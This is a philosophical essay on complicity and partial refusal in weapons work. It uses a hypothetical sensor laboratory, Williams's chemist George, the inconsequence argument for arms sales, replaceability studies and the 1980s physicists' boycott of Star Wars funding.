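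Lawson's *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (2011) would widen Kutz's principle to cover everyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* argues that Kutz brings in group agency too early, and that philosophers should first work out cases with one wrongdoer and one helper. The laboratory and the manufacturer are closer to that simpler case.

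### Knowing contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked in conflict zones, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin object that Kutz blurs the difference between participating in a project and contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. A country can lend warships to another without entering its war.

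Lepora and Goodin think a helper can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes things worse. The helper need only voluntarily do something that contributes to another person's wrong, and either know that it contributes and that the other person's act is wrong or be at fault for not knowing. Lepora and Goodin describe one scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and another who does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. They consider both complicit in producing weapons of mass destruction.

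Some philosophers hold that moral responsibility requires intention. Lepora and Goodin reply that contributors do intend the act of contributing. A donor whose money will buy weapons intends to sign the cheque, even if she doesn't intend the killing that follows.

The laboratory's staff therefore cannot defend themselves by saying they never wanted anyone attacked, but they can say they did not know the army would attack people it had no right to kill. If they couldn't have found out, or had no duty to, Lepora and Goodin would not hold them at all responsible for contributing to the killing. But a company that sells targeting sensors to an arms manufacturer year after year should probably find out which armies buy the munitions and what those armies have done before.

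Complicity, in this sense, can be the right choice. Lepora and Goodin describe their conditions as a minimum that leaves a person with "a case to answer", which may have a good answer. According to the University of Essex's record of the book, they apply their account to aid organizations in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the genocide. Aid workers there could admit that they were helping killers and still argue that leaving the refugees without aid would have been worse. The laboratory's staff could argue similarly if the munition was protecting a country from invasion. They would then be defending their contribution, whereas partial refusers usually deny making one.

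### Putting numbers on blame

Lepora and Goodin make the blame for an act of complicity a function of four factors:

- Badness is how bad the principal wrong is. It does not measure how much blame the wrongdoer deserves, since a man who kills because someone threatens his wife does something terrible but may deserve less blame than the person who threatened her.
- Responsibility depends on voluntariness and on the two kinds of knowledge that complicity requires, and falls to zero if any of these is missing.
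- Contribution is how much the helper's act adds, or might add, to the wrong.
- Shared purpose is how far the helper has the same aims as the wrongdoer.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, writes the function as an equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

One of several components of contribution is centrality, the probability that the wrong, if it is committed, will be committed in a way that requires the helper's act. If there is a 70% chance that the attack would need the laboratory's sensor and a 30% chance that it would happen some other way, the sensor's centrality is 0.7. Lepora and Goodin calculate centrality from what people could expect beforehand, so a back-up assassin who never has to fire still has some.

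Proximity falls as more choices and chance events lie between the contribution and the wrong. A contribution also counts for more if it is irreversible and locks in later steps. Timing matters because people can contribute after the fact, by condoning a wrong and so encouraging the next one. The remaining components are whether the helper made the plan or followed it, and how far the helper adjusts to what the others do. In a summary of the book, Goodin and Lepora also mention how often the helper contributes, which would count against a laboratory that delivers a new version every year.

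Suppose the army has a public record of unlawful attacks, so the staff should have known what it might do. With invented numbers, let their responsibility be 1, the maximum, and the badness of the attack be 8 out of 10. They share no purpose with the army. Their contribution is 0.5 if they supply only the research and 0.9 if they also carry out the final weaponization step.

For supplying the research alone, their blame is 1 × 8 × 0.5 = 4. If they had also done the fitting, it would have been 1 × 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. Refusing the fitting therefore reduced their blame by a little under half. Refusing to supply the manufacturer at all would have reduced it to zero.

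A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery but has no responsibility for it, so multiplying the two sensibly gives no blame. Many other formulas would give the same result, but they differ on how much a partial refusal reduces blame. If one took the square root of contribution before multiplying, blame would be about 5.7 for the research alone and 7.6 with the fitting, so the refusal would have removed only a quarter of it. It is hard to see what evidence could settle which formula is right.

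The addition causes more trouble, because it requires badness and shared purpose to be measured in the same unit. An enthusiast for the war who contributes only 0.2 but has a shared purpose of 3 would, with full responsibility, have a blame score of 1.6 + 3 = 4.6, slightly more than the laboratory's 4. If someone scores badness out of 100 instead of 10 and leaves shared purpose as it was, the laboratory gets 40 and the enthusiast gets 19, so their order reverses although neither has acted differently.

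Contribution is hard to measure even on its own. Research usually comes early, so its proximity is low, but it is highly irreversible because the manufacturer cannot unlearn a method. The fitting is closer to the attack and much easier to undo. Someone who cares mainly about proximity will rate the research's contribution far below the fitting's, while someone who shares Forge's concern about lasting designs may rate the two similarly. If the research scored 0.85 instead of 0.5, the refusal would reduce blame only from 7.2 to 6.8.

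Centrality has its own problem, because it depends on how finely one divides the ways of committing the wrong. If using the laboratory's sensor and using a rival's sensor are separate ways, the laboratory is essential to the first, but it may not be essential if both count as using a guided munition.

A single number also does not show what the blame is for. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of people's blameworthiness from its degree. The laboratory's staff might deserve a good deal of blame for arming the army and very little for the particular killing, and a score of 4 could refer to either.

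The formula is more useful as a "decision heuristic", which is what the book's abstract calls it. The refusal lowers blame without removing it if the research contributes something, the fitting would contribute more, and blame rises with contribution. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require a particular number or any multiplication.

The refusal might achieve even more than the formula suggests, because the formula applies only to people who are complicit in someone else's wrong. Lepora and Goodin call people who commit a wrong together co-principals, and hold each of them fully responsible. In the online summary's example, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harm, but consultants who customize and install a system for an oppressive regime to track innocent people are co-principals. If the wrong is knowingly arming a criminal army, fitting the sensor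 would resemble the consultants' work, and refusing would keep the laboratory from becoming a co-principal. If the wrong is the killing itself, soldiers commit it, and the laboratory would have been a contributor rather than a co-principal even if its staff had fitted the sensor.

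## The view that only the difference made to the outcome counts

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. Poor health limits the work he can do, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says he cannot take it because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that refusing will not close the laboratory, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

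The philosopher Bernard Williams used this case in *Against Utilitarianism* to criticize utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. Consequentialists judge an act by comparing its outcome with the outcomes of the alternatives. They conclude that George should take the post, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought they would also have to call this answer obvious, whereas many people doubt that it is right.

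In the longer text, Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Williams considers whether less direct effects could change the verdict. If taking the job leads to the better outcome, a utilitarian cannot give much weight to the guilt George might feel for years afterwards, because on this view he has done nothing to feel guilty about. George is also not prominent enough for many people to follow his example. If he knows that refusing will lead to a worse outcome, a utilitarian holds him responsible for that outcome. Williams calls this idea negative responsibility and thinks it is incompatible with a proper regard for integrity.

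Consequentialists apply the same test to George, who would contribute nothing to the weapon if he refused, and to the sensor laboratory, which goes on supplying research. For them, the laboratory's refusal to fit the sensor matters only for how it changes the attack. If its staff would have fitted the sensor more slowly than the manufacturer's engineers, they arguably should have taken the work.

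### The inconsequence argument

Governments use similar reasoning to defend arms exports. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then the British foreign secretary, thought its origin hardly mattered: "They could buy CS gas from the US." The political theorist James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this defence the inconsequence argument. Its steps are roughly these:

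1. If this supplier refuses, another will supply an equivalent weapon.
2. So the victims will be no worse off if this supplier sells than if it refuses.
3. Supplying a weapon is permissible if it leaves the victims no worse off.
4. So this sale is permissible.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper, describes a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody else is always willing to do those jobs. Few people would accept this excuse from a torturer, yet Glover thinks the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who makes moral decisions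 mainly by their consequences.

Glover thinks it doesn't help to reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. He draws on David Lyons's argument that consequentialists who ask this question must describe the act fully. The scientist is proposing that biologists accept weapons jobs when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them, not that every biologist should work on weapons. If everyone followed his proposal, there would be about as much weapons research as before.

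Christensen distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the retrospective version, the seller says that the sale made no difference. In the prospective version, the seller says that the available evidence made a difference unlikely. Two of his cases show what is wrong with relying on the retrospective version:

- In *Evidence*, the seller has seen strong evidence that nobody else is offering the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price, and sells anyway. It later turns out that other suppliers were offering them, so the sale made no difference.
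- In *Ignorance*, a sale makes no difference and the evidence beforehand suggested that it would not, but the official who authorized it never looked at the evidence.

The retrospective version approves both sales. Christensen agrees that the sale in *Evidence* was permissible relative to the facts, but thinks it was impermissible relative to the evidence, because the seller was prepared to risk serious harm to innocent people. The official in *Ignorance* also seems to have acted wrongly. People buy weapons to affect other people, and they usually choose a supplier because it offers something that others don't, such as a better price. An official who hasn't looked into a particular sale to an oppressive regime should therefore presume that it will make a difference for the worse.

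Consequentialists disagree about these cases. Objective consequentialists, who judge acts by their actual results, might permit both sales, while subjective consequentialists, who ask whether the agent considered the likely consequences when deciding, can condemn both.

The prospective version suits subjective consequentialists better, but it demands a lot of knowledge. Besides knowing that other suppliers exist, the seller needs to know how much they can deliver, when and at what price, and whether their governments are likely to refuse or revoke the export licences. Britain sometimes issues open licences that set no limit on quantity and require no record of value. As Christensen says, a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed companies to sell cannot plausibly claim to know that the sales change nothing.

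The sensor laboratory's sales give it some evidence about this. The manufacturer keeps buying each new version, which it would be unlikely to do if last year's sensor, or a rival's, were just as good for the money.

The staff can also ask whether they would stop selling if the rival went out of business. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls a sale conditional if the exporter makes it only because it is unlikely to make a difference, and unconditional if the exporter would have sold regardless. A laboratory that would keep selling without the rival isn't selling *because* it is replaceable, even if it is replaceable. But consequentialists do not usually think that intentions affect whether an act is permissible, so they would say this tells us about the staff's character and would still ask what effects the sale has.

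### Replacements and the posts they leave

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) applies the same reasoning to choosing a career. Suppose a doctor working for a charity saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone who would have saved nine. The difference she makes by taking the job is one life a week.

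MacAskill applies the same comparison to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes climate change worse only if more carbon dioxide is emitted with her in the job than would be with her replacement. If she cares about emissions and the replacement wouldn't, she might even reduce them. He compares her with Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

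He does not think this justifies every job, and he rules out careers such as contract killing. For the sake of argument, he also grants Williams that George has a strong reason to refuse because he deeply opposes chemical weapons. He also notices that a replacement may harm different people. If a financial trader's speculation hurts some poor families and her replacement's would have hurt others, the total harm may be the same, but some families are worse off because of her. Similarly, two sensors could make the same number of errors but mistake different things for targets. The second step of the inconsequence argument then fails for the people whom only the laboratory's sensor would have mistaken for targets.

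Comparing a person with their replacement is also too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the "Simple Analysis" and corrects it for the "Iteration Effect", in which the replacement would leave another post, someone else would fill that one, and so on.

George's case shows how this changes the sum. Suppose George would advance chemical weapons by 2 units a year and the zealous rival by 5. On the simple comparison, George prevents 3 units of progress by taking the post. But suppose the rival then gets a job at a second weapons laboratory, ahead of a chemist who would have contributed 4 units and who now goes into pharmaceuticals. With George in the first post, the two laboratories make 2 + 5 = 7 units of progress. Without him, they make 5 + 4 = 9. George therefore prevents 2 units, because he keeps the third chemist out of weapons work rather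 than the rival.

The chain of replacements can also make a refusal more effective than it looks. The manufacturer's engineers might stop work on another munition to fit the laboratory's sensor. If nobody takes over their old work, the refusal delays that munition, even if this one arrives on time. If the manufacturer instead hires two more people from a car company, the refusal delays the production of some cars.

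### Calculating a delay

Many refusals delay a weapon without stopping it. In those cases, it is useful to ask how long the delay is at each stage. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the munition would be in service for 60 months, until a fixed date when the army replaces it. If the laboratory refuses only to fit the sensor, the manufacturer's engineers need 3 months to learn how to do it, so the army loses 3/60, or 5%, of the munition's use. If the laboratory withholds the research, the manufacturer needs 24 months to develop an equivalent sensor or find one elsewhere, and the army loses 24/60, or 40%.

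If the laboratory refuses both, the total delay depends on whether the two delays overlap. If the engineers can learn to do the fitting with a dummy sensor while they wait for the real one, they will be ready long before it arrives. The total is then 24 months, the longer of the two delays, and refusing to do the fitting adds nothing. If they can't start learning until they have the new sensor, the delays add up to 27 months.

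| What the laboratory refuses | Delay | Use lost |
|---|---|---|
| The fitting only | 3 months | 5% |
| The research only | 24 months | 40% |
| Both, if the delays overlap | 24 months | 40% |
| Both, if one delay follows the other | 27 months | 45% |

With these numbers, the manufacturer needs the staff more for the research they still supply than for the weapon work they refuse. But research isn't always the harder stage to replace. If a rival already had an equivalent sensor and only the laboratory's staff knew how to make it survive being fired from a gun, refusing the weapon work could easily cause the longer delay. The partial refusal would then achieve nearly everything that a complete one could. On the outcome-based view, what matters is whether the staff refuse at the stage where they are hardest to replace.

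The percentages measure months of use, which may be a poor guide to harm. If the army would commit its one unlawful attack in the munition's second month of service, a 3-month delay might prevent the attack, or the army might use an older weapon instead. If the army would keep the munition for 60 months no matter when it arrived, a delay would postpone the period of use without shortening it.

The staff will also rarely know in advance how long the delay would be. Suppose they think it equally likely that a rival could supply an equivalent sensor at once and that the manufacturer would have to spend 24 months developing one. The expected delay from withholding the research is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 24 = 12 months, or 20% of the munition's use. The staff therefore have a much weaker defence if someone else will only probably supply the sensor than if someone else certainly will.

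### Small differences that add up

Shelly Kagan, a consequentialist philosopher, used expected difference to answer the claim that one purchase or one act of pollution is too small to change anything. His reasoning also applies to the laboratory's sales. Suppose the manufacturer starts a new batch of 100 munitions each time it has collected 100 sensors. One more sensor will probably change nothing, but it has a 1 in 100 chance of completing a set and leading to 100 more munitions. Its expected effect is 1/100 × 100, or one munition, the same as if each sensor led to one munition. This works only if the seller has no idea how full the current set is and the manufacturer responds to the supply. If the army has ordered a fixed number of munitions, one extra sensor may sit in a warehouse.

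Sometimes each contribution has an effect, but one too small for anybody to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. A week later, having developed scruples, they return and each take a single bean from every villager's plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any one villager. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, which here is a whole lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, calls this rule the Principle of Divisibility.

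Adam Elga (2023) offers a more formal reply in *Against the no-difference argument*. In his example, a thousand people can each raise a hand, and each raised hand turns up a machine by one level. The victim feels nothing at level 0 and horrible discomfort at level 1,000, but can't tell any two neighbouring levels apart. The argument Elga attacks rests on the assumptions that no level is worse than the one just below it and that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed not to leave the victim worse off.

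He shows that these cannot both be true by imagining a choice between two lotteries. The first sets the machine to a random level from 0 to 999. The second uses the same draw but sets the machine one level higher, from 1 to 1,000. Whatever the draw, the victim is only one level higher in the second lottery, which is no worse by the first assumption. By the second assumption, it is therefore permissible to give the victim the second lottery. But both lotteries give the same chance of each level from 1 to 999. The second only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of feeling nothing with a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, which is plainly worse for the victim.

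This is a problem for a laboratory that improves its sensor slightly every few months and says that no single improvement matters, but not for one that says a rival would have supplied the same sensor. If so, the outcome is exactly the same whoever supplies it, and the defence doesn't need the assumption that neighbouring levels on the machine are equally good. Elga's paper covers small increments but not replacement.

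A better reply to the replacement defence is that an extra supplier changes the market. Christensen notes that firms which join an arms market may drive down prices, so that oppressive regimes can afford more weapons. Suppose the manufacturer has $10 million to spend on sensors. If the rival is the only seller and charges $10,000 each, the manufacturer buys 1,000. If competition from the laboratory brings the price down to $8,000, it buys 1,250. Even if the rival would have supplied any particular sensor in the laboratory's place, the manufacturer would have had fewer sensors without the laboratory. A buyer might instead spend the savings on something else, and Christensen allows that a few oppressive governments would spend some of the money on their people's needs.

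### Other effects of refusing

Unlike Williams, Glover thinks the side effects of a decision like George's are often important enough to change the verdict. A chemist who turns down weapons work may find something more useful to do, whereas the next candidate probably wasn't choosing jobs for their social value. Refusing on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. It also lets the chemist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubts that people can confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives.

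Some of these effects can reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. One of his examples is a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying it makes others less willing to buy. Similarly, one laboratory's refusal might make it easier for the next to refuse. It is hard to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

Glover admits that side effects won't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work may have little influence on anyone and a great deal to lose, and George is close to that position. Side effects also support partial refusal less than they support leaving altogether. The laboratory's staff would look odd campaigning against a munition that carries their sensor, and refusing to fit it frees them from only a small part of the work.

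Two suppliers can also make the replacement defence true for each other. If the laboratory and its rival both have the sensor, either can say that refusing alone would not delay the munition, though refusing together would delay it by 24 months. A consequentialist can accept this and still think that they ought to try to refuse together. Donald Regan argues along these lines that people should be disposed to join with others who are willing to bring about the best result they can achieve together. But if the rival will sell no matter what, Regan's account gives the laboratory no reason to act as if it had a partner.

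### When nobody is worse off

The third step of the inconsequence argument says that a sale is permissible if it would change nothing, including prices, other suppliers and the people harmed. Many people who reject consequentialism accept something like this in extreme cases. In another of Williams's examples, a traveller called Jim finds twenty villagers about to be shot, and the captain offers to spare nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Many deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, believe that Jim may do it. But most of them would not let him kill someone in a neighbouring village who was in no danger, so it seems to matter to them that the villager would have died anyway.

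In Victor Tadros's version of the example, the soldier intends to kill only one villager, and if Jim does it instead, Jim gets some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks "it is surely wrong for Jim to kill". A strict consequentialist has to find some bad side effect or accept that Jim should shoot.

This is a strong objection to the claim that an act is always permissible when it leaves nobody worse off, but it less clearly condemns arms suppliers. As Christensen points out, Jim intends the death, because killing the villager is how he gets the jellybeans, whereas many exporters only foresee that buyers may use their weapons against innocent people. If rebels blew up the weapons just after delivery, the exporter would still have the money. Like these exporters, the laboratory's staff only foresee that others may use their work to harm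 innocent people.

Christensen suggests another objection, that even a seller who intends no harm treats other people's misfortune as an opportunity. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but does so by helping the bereaved. An arms seller who relies on the inconsequence argument profits by helping to cause the misfortune, and takes advantage of the fact that several suppliers could arm the victims' attackers. Christensen only sketches this objection. His main reply is that a sale can insult the victims even if it doesn't add to the violence they suffer.

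The philosopher Richard Chappell doubts that a contribution matters in itself when it makes no difference. In *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), he imagines a demon who holds a referendum on blowing up the world. The demon will do it unless at least 50 people vote against, but will torture one puppy for every vote against. One voter knows that 50 people have already voted against. A fifty-first vote would arguably contribute to saving the world, but the only difference it would make is that another puppy is tortured. Chappell thinks the voter should not cast it, even if the only thing lost by voting were a lollipop. He argues that if an unnecessary contribution to something as important as saving the world can't outweigh a lollipop, such contributions have almost no value.

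Kutz holds the Dresden airmen accountable for a firestorm that none of them could have prevented, which is hard to reconcile with this view. But Chappell's example is about reasons to join in something good. Someone can agree that a fifty-first vote to save the world is pointless and still think, as the jellybean case suggests, that there is a reason not to be the fifty-first person to join in a killing. Chappell also allows that people who make unnecessary contributions may be acting badly, and denies only that the contribution is what makes their acts bad.

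### How replaceability affects people's judgments

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested whether people hold someone less responsible for an outcome if others could have taken that person's place. Participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship was always built. They saw how many other villagers could have done each job, and rated each builder's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100. Half the participants in each experiment instead rated gears in a machine that had spare gears.

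Wu and Gerstenberg define replaceability as the probability that at least one substitute would have been available. If there are *n* possible substitutes, and substitute *i* would have been available with probability *pᵢ*, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*)

If three substitutes would each be available 75% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that at least one is available is about 0.98. If each would be available only 25% of the time, it is about 0.58.

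Three experiments each had 100 participants, 50 rating people and 50 rating gears. Participants in the first two were recruited online, and those in the third were Stanford undergraduates. In the first experiment, each builder had between zero and three possible substitutes. In the fitted model, a builder whom nobody could replace got about 88 points, and the rating fell by 28 points (95% interval 19 to 38) as replaceability rose from 0 to 1. The first substitute made the most difference. In the second experiment, which also varied how busy the substitutes were, the corresponding drop was 13 points (interval 1 to 24). A builder with four readily available substitutes averaged 63 points, and one with four busy substitutes averaged about 70. The third experiment also varied how busy the builder was, and the drop for replaceability was 16 points (interval 9 to 22).

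In the first experiment, the replaceability model best fitted 32 of the 50 participants who rated builders. The other 18 were closer to giving every builder the same responsibility. One participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, however many people were available.

These results only partly support the outcome-based view. If responsibility depended entirely on the difference a person made, a builder whom someone else was certain to replace would get no points. In the first experiment, that builder still gets about 60 points under the model. Most participants seem to have counted both the contribution and the difference it made.

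The experiments show only how people judge, so a consequentialist could say that the remaining 60 points are a mistake. They are also about credit for a ship. Participants gave similar ratings to gears, which nobody holds morally responsible, so they were probably judging causal responsibility more than moral responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes as well, and cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people agreed to have a mouse killed for money when they were trading in a market than when they decided alone. In a market, each trader could think that someone else would make the deal.

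## The view that refusal has worth beyond the harm it prevents

In the 1980s the Cornell biologist Tom Eisner turned down a research grant from the US Army. He is one of several refusers in Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 magazine issue on Pentagon funding. Eisner said the research had no military applications, so refusing the grant could hardly have delayed a weapon. He refused because he thought military money had no place in a university.

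People who admire Eisner's refusal may think that it kept him true to his convictions, that taking the money would have expressed support for something wrong, or that his example encouraged others. Encouraging others can also prevent harm, but through their decisions rather than the labour the refuser withholds. These arguments may not apply to the sensor laboratory, which declines one job and keeps selling sensors.

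### Integrity and clean hands

Williams was concerned with more than the distress George would feel in a chemical weapons laboratory. Utilitarians want people's projects to succeed, and George's opposition to chemical warfare is one of his projects, so they count it alongside his family's income and everyone else's interests. If the total favours taking the job, they conclude that George should set his opposition aside.

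Williams thought this misunderstands what a commitment is. People can give up many of their preferences if they get enough in return. But they build their lives around a few convictions, and their decisions come from those convictions. Someone ready to drop a conviction whenever other people's choices changed the total would not really hold it. In George's case, much of the total depends on how zealous another chemist is. Williams complained that utilitarianism makes George a mere channel between everybody's projects and the best outcome, and cuts him off from his own convictions.

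Bernard Williams did not think that commitments always outweigh other considerations. He thought Jim should probably shoot one villager to save the other nineteen, though he denied that this was obvious. Commitments can also be bad. A chemist who had devoted his life to nerve gas would lose part of himself by giving it up, but hardly anyone would count that as a reason to continue.

Critics reply that George just puts his own moral purity ahead of the people who would die because the rival worked faster. Williams answered in a later essay that whether this is fair depends on what the refuser is thinking about. He accepted that refusing can be self-indulgent when a person mainly wants to be someone who doesn't make chemical weapons, but a person who refuses because of what the weapons do to people is acting on a conviction about the weapons.

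If the laboratory's staff object to what the munition does to people, they have much the same reason to stop selling the sensor that finds those people. Few people would admire George's integrity if he turned down the post but sent the weapons laboratory his latest results every month. If the staff object only to fitting the sensor to the munition themselves, they are consistent, but they are mostly protecting their self-image.

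Consistency can't be the whole of integrity, though, because it has no obvious stopping point. Andy Ruina, who taught mechanics at Cornell, told Science for the People that he took no Defense Department money because he didn't want to be in the killing business. He admitted that he was in it anyway, since he taught officer cadets and students who would go on to work for companies like General Dynamics. The Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz went further and decided to stop teaching physics to physics and engineering majors, because they might go on to make weapons. His position is more consistent than Ruina's, but it also denies instruction to students who would never work on weapons.

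Ruina's refusal seems to have had integrity even though it was partial, because he was open about what he still contributed. He also had a reason to keep teaching mechanics, which mostly serves purposes other than weapons. That reason also applies to the laboratory's general research, but not to its sales to the manufacturer.

Two other scientists in the same issue came to distrust the kind of distinction the laboratory makes. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, could have kept his Air Force funding and refused only money from President Reagan's missile shield programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He decided against making so fine a distinction and concentrated on medical imaging. Richard Ruquist's own calculations had convinced him that a missile shield would be vulnerable, but he stayed with a defence contractor because deployment seemed decades away.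 He later called this "somewhat dishonest", and he left in 1987 after the government announced plans for early deployment.

### Expressed harms

Suppose survivors of the army's unlawful attack find the laboratory's name on a fragment of the munition and learn that the laboratory's staff knew where the sensors were going. The survivors may reasonably conclude that the staff cared very little whether they lived or died. Christensen calls this injury an expressed harm. People suffer it when someone's act gives them reason to think that the person gives too little weight to their interests or status, and the thought makes them worse off.

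Legal theorists already had the similar-sounding idea of an expressive harm, which someone inflicts only if they have the demeaning attitude. On one account, they can inflict it even if the victim never finds out or feels no distress. An expressed harm requires the victim's experience but not the attitude. In Christensen's example, Carol declines an invitation to Fay's birthday party because she will be on holiday. Fay knows that Carol is friendly with two colleagues whom their employer suspended for making homophobic comments to Fay, and takes the reply as a homophobic snub. Fay suffers an expressed harm even though Carol meant no insult.

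Because expressed harms reduce people's welfare, consequentialists can count them. Christensen uses them to answer the inconsequence argument, the defence that someone else would have supplied the weapons anyway. Suppose three companies offer an army the same sensor and the army buys from one of them. If that company withdraws, another makes the sale, so the physical harm stays the same. But the army's victims then have two offers to feel insulted by instead of three. Christensen therefore calls the physical harm substitutive and the expressed harm additive. His real example is a London arms fair to which the British government has invited representatives of Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The invitations can insult those governments' victims even if no British company sells anything.

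If the harm lies in what victims perceive, a supplier could avoid it by selling in secret. Christensen replies that the arms trade needs openness for other reasons, such as rooting out corruption. That is a good case for openness, but many people would say that a secret sale is just as disrespectful as a public one. They would be objecting to the seller's actual attitude, which brings back the expressive harms that Christensen set aside because consequentialists find them hard to accept. He also allows that an insult can be outweighed, and the insult is a much smaller harm than the attack itself.

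If the laboratory refused the fitting in a private meeting, the survivors know only about the sensor, so the refusal does not soften the insult. If it refused publicly, they could take this as a sign of scruples, but it seems at least as reasonable to take it as proof that the staff understood what the munition was for, found it too objectionable to build, and sold the part anyway.

Christensen thinks suppliers can sometimes change how victims understand a sale, but his example is expensive. He suggests that Britain might have given Hong Kong's democracy movement a large share of the profits from the tear gas that police fired at it. Declining to fit a sensor, by contrast, costs the laboratory one contract. Cutting off the manufacturer after reports of unlawful attacks would probably do more than that to convince survivors that their lives had mattered. But victims are unlikely to take the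 laboratory's general research as a message about themselves, so none of this gives it much reason to stop that research.

Supplying research can also express support for a weapon to politicians and the public. In 1985 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to prevent this by declaring that accepting SDI research "in no way constitutes an institutional position" on the programme, according to Physics Today. Some physicists thought the disclaimer would not work. Vera Kistiakowsky, who taught at MIT, complained the next year that SDI officials were equating participation with support. The laboratory has a similar problem if the manufacturer names it in a sales brochure, whatever its staff have said about building weapons.

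### How one refusal can lead to others

David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He did not think a trustworthy missile shield was possible. He wrote that his decision would not stop the programme, but that there would be no programme if everyone who knew such a shield was impossible refused to take part. He concluded that "every individual's decision makes a difference".

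The conclusion needs another step, such as Glover's spiral, in which each refusal makes the next one easier. On that account, how much difference Parnas made depends on who saw him refuse.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can work in crowds, and his model fits suppliers too. Suppose each of ten suppliers will refuse only after a certain number of others have. The first needs none, the second needs one, and so on up to nine for the tenth. The first refusal prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all ten refuse. But if the second supplier needed two earlier refusals instead of one, the first would refuse and nobody would follow. Two almost identical groups can therefore produce ten refusals or one, and the first refuser can rarely tell which group it is in.

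Others can copy only what they see, and when the laboratory declines to do the fitting but keeps selling the sensor, rival sensor makers see nothing that would lead them to stop selling theirs. Only people able to do the fitting could copy the refusal. If all of them did, there would be no munition, so a partial refusal could in principle stop a weapon. But here those people are engineers at an arms manufacturer, who are among the least likely to refuse.

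### The physicists' pledge

The campaign to refuse SDI money began in mid-1985 with physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois. In a pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society, signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to a programme whose managers were using prestigious institutions to win support in Congress. Signatories at Princeton hoped to create the impression that the scientific community did not support SDI, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

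The pledge spread quickly, reaching more than 40 campuses by October 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At 12 of them, most of the physics faculty had signed. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. Steve Nadis, writing in Science for the People at the start of 1988, put the total at more than 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide. The American signatories included 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 highest-rated physics departments.

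A survey from the same period suggests that this went further than most physicists wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, who opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77% to 21%. Many of them therefore objected to the weapon but not to the research behind it, which is roughly the position of a partial refuser.

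The SDI office said in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". The funding figures partly support this. According to Robert Krinsky's article in Science for the People, SDI money for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, while the pledge was spreading, then fell to $101.3 million in 1987, all in constant 1982 dollars. Nobody knows how much universities would have taken without the pledge, but the programme found willing researchers. James Ionson, who ran the SDI office that funded them, had set out to recruit the country's most brilliant minds. When many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one".

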